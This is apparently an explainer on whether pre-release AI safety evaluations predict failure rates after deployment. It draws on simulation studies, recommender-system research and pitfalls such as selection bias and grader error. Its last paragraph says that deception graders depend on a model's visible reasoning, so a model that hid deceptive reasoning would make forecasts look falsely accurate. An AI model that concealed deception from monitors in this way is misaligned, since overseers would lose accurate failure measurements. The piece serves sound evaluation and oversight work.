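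Outsiders usually can't read a model's hidden reasoning either. Without it, the average error for deceptive and other misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, though the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor could use WildChat to spot a large problem, but with errors this big couldn't check whether a model meets a limit such as 20 failures per 100,000.

### Forecasting failures too rare to simulate

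OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Jones and colleagues target such rare failures by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test.

Their forecasts of the single riskiest query in a larger set were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe system. They also used the forecasts to choose which of two models would find the more dangerous query for a given amount of computation. The choice was correct 63% of the time, barely better than the 54% from always choosing the option that won more often. As with Deployment Simulation, large differences were easier to forecast than small ones, and the choice was correct 79% of the time when the real difference was more than a hundredfold.

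None of these results came from a real release. The researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each experiment and treated some as the test and others as the deployment, so the forecasts weren't tested against attackers who adapt to the model. They suggest updating the forecasts with production queries as they arrive, which would remove some of the mismatch between the test and real use, and a canary would be a natural place to try this.

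### The record from recommendation systems

Companies that recommend products, films or articles have compared offline tests with A/B tests for much longer, and the early results were discouraging. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) compared two ways of recommending papers, by their words and by their citations. In offline tests, the word-based approach looked five to fifteen times as effective as the citation-based one, but with real users it was only slightly better.

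*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) used 39 A/B tests of a commercial system. It estimated each new version's results from old logs, giving more weight to recommendations that the new version would have been more likely to make. The correlation between these estimates and the A/B results ranged from −0.15 to 0.49, depending on how the method limited extreme weights. The best method wrongly rejected 16% of real improvements and the worst rejected 64%, so a better calculation on the same data can help a lot.

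Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, found a more consistent relationship between offline scores and online performance for 11 recommenders in six simulated environments, but online gains diminished as offline scores improved. *Recommender Systems* (2023) still listed the weak or missing correlation between offline and online comparisons as an open challenge.

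More recent work shows that how well an offline test predicts production results depends on which result a company wants to predict. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, divided users of the German online shop OTTO into five groups and gave each a different setting of one recommendation model. Over two weeks, the groups saw about 26.5 million recommendations. The offline test measured recall, which is how often the model's top 20 suggestions include the item a user goes on to click. A 1% increase in recall came with 0.9% more clicks but 0.2% fewer purchases per click. These estimates are less precise than the number of recommendations implies, because they rest on only five settings of a single model, and they may not apply to a different one.

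Evidence from 2026 is still mixed. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) reports that traditional offline measures often don't correlate strongly with A/B results, but *A/B Agent* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's overall scores for proposed product changes and the changes' later A/B results. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) examined 183 changes from an archive of Upworthy website tests and found only a weak relationship between offline evaluations and A/B results. His decision rule sent all of them to an A/B test.

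*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) offers a useful order for investigating a failed forecast. Developers should first check that the offline label represents the outcome they care about, then that the grader responds to real differences between versions, and only then that the suite has the right mix of cases. A better mix of cases can't make up for a bad label, such as thumbs-up clicks that reward flattery.

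### Why good evidence is slow to arrive

A developer that releases four versions a year can check its forecasts only four times in that year. Forecasts for twenty behaviours in one release are not twenty independent checks, because one fault in the simulation can distort many of them. If a team scores only whether the overall failure rate went up or down, random guesses would be right five times in a row about 3% of the time. The team would therefore need more than a year without a wrong forecast to rule out luck with reasonable confidence.

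The releases are also a biased sample. Versions that fail the suite never reach a canary, so nobody finds out if the suite rejects a good one. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* treats such rejections as worse than letting a poor version into an A/B test, since a company can end a bad test but never learns about an improvement it didn't try. That reasoning suits film recommendations better than systems that can do serious harm.

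Releasing only the versions that score well also makes a good test suite look less predictive than it is. Suppose test scores and production results correlate at 0.7 across all the versions a team builds, and both follow a normal distribution. If the team releases only the better-scoring half, the correlation among released versions falls to about 0.5. If it releases only the top tenth, the correlation falls to about 0.37. It falls because the released versions cover a narrower range of test scores.

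Schultzberg points out that once a team releases or rejects changes on offline results alone, it can no longer tell whether those results still predict anything. He recommends randomised audits, in which the team still runs an A/B test on some of these changes. An AI developer could do this for minor failures, or have a person approve each of the agent's actions, but it should not expose the public to a version that failed a serious safety test just to check the test. A safer option is to run the revised suite on the withdrawn version, whose production failures are already on record. The failure that prompted the repair shouldn't count, since the developers built the suite to catch it, but the version's other failure rates would be a reasonable check.

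Changes during the measurement also cause problems. In OpenAI's data, a behaviour's rate often varied more from week to week within a release than between one release and the next, partly because the company changed system prompts and made other adjustments. A developer should avoid such changes during a canary where it safely can. When a new safeguard can't wait, the developer should record when it was added and score the periods before and after it separately. A forecast can also lead to a change that makes it wrong, for example if the team adds a filter because the forecast was high. The team should then make a new forecast with the filter in place and keep the old one on record.

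*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that users may also write different prompts for a new model, so a comparison on fixed prompts can favour one version while a live A/B test favours another. If customers learn that the shop's agent now handles complicated returns, they will send it more of them. The agent's overall failure rate could then rise even if it handles each kind of request as well as the suite predicted.

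Using the same grader before and after the release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the grader's errors. Suppose the true failure rate is 50 per 100,000 and the grader catches one failure in five. The suite will forecast 10, the canary will measure 10, and the forecast will look perfect. Schultzberg warns that a comparison can reverse if the grader is more accurate on one version than the other. If it catches 80% of the old version's 50 failures and half of the new version's 60, the rate will appear to fall from 40 to 30 when it has risen from 50 to 60.

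Human labels for some replies, including ones the grader passed, are especially important for deception, because OpenAI's graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect it. If a new model's reasoning no longer showed when it was being deceptive, the forecast and the measured rate would both fall, and the forecast would still appear accurate.
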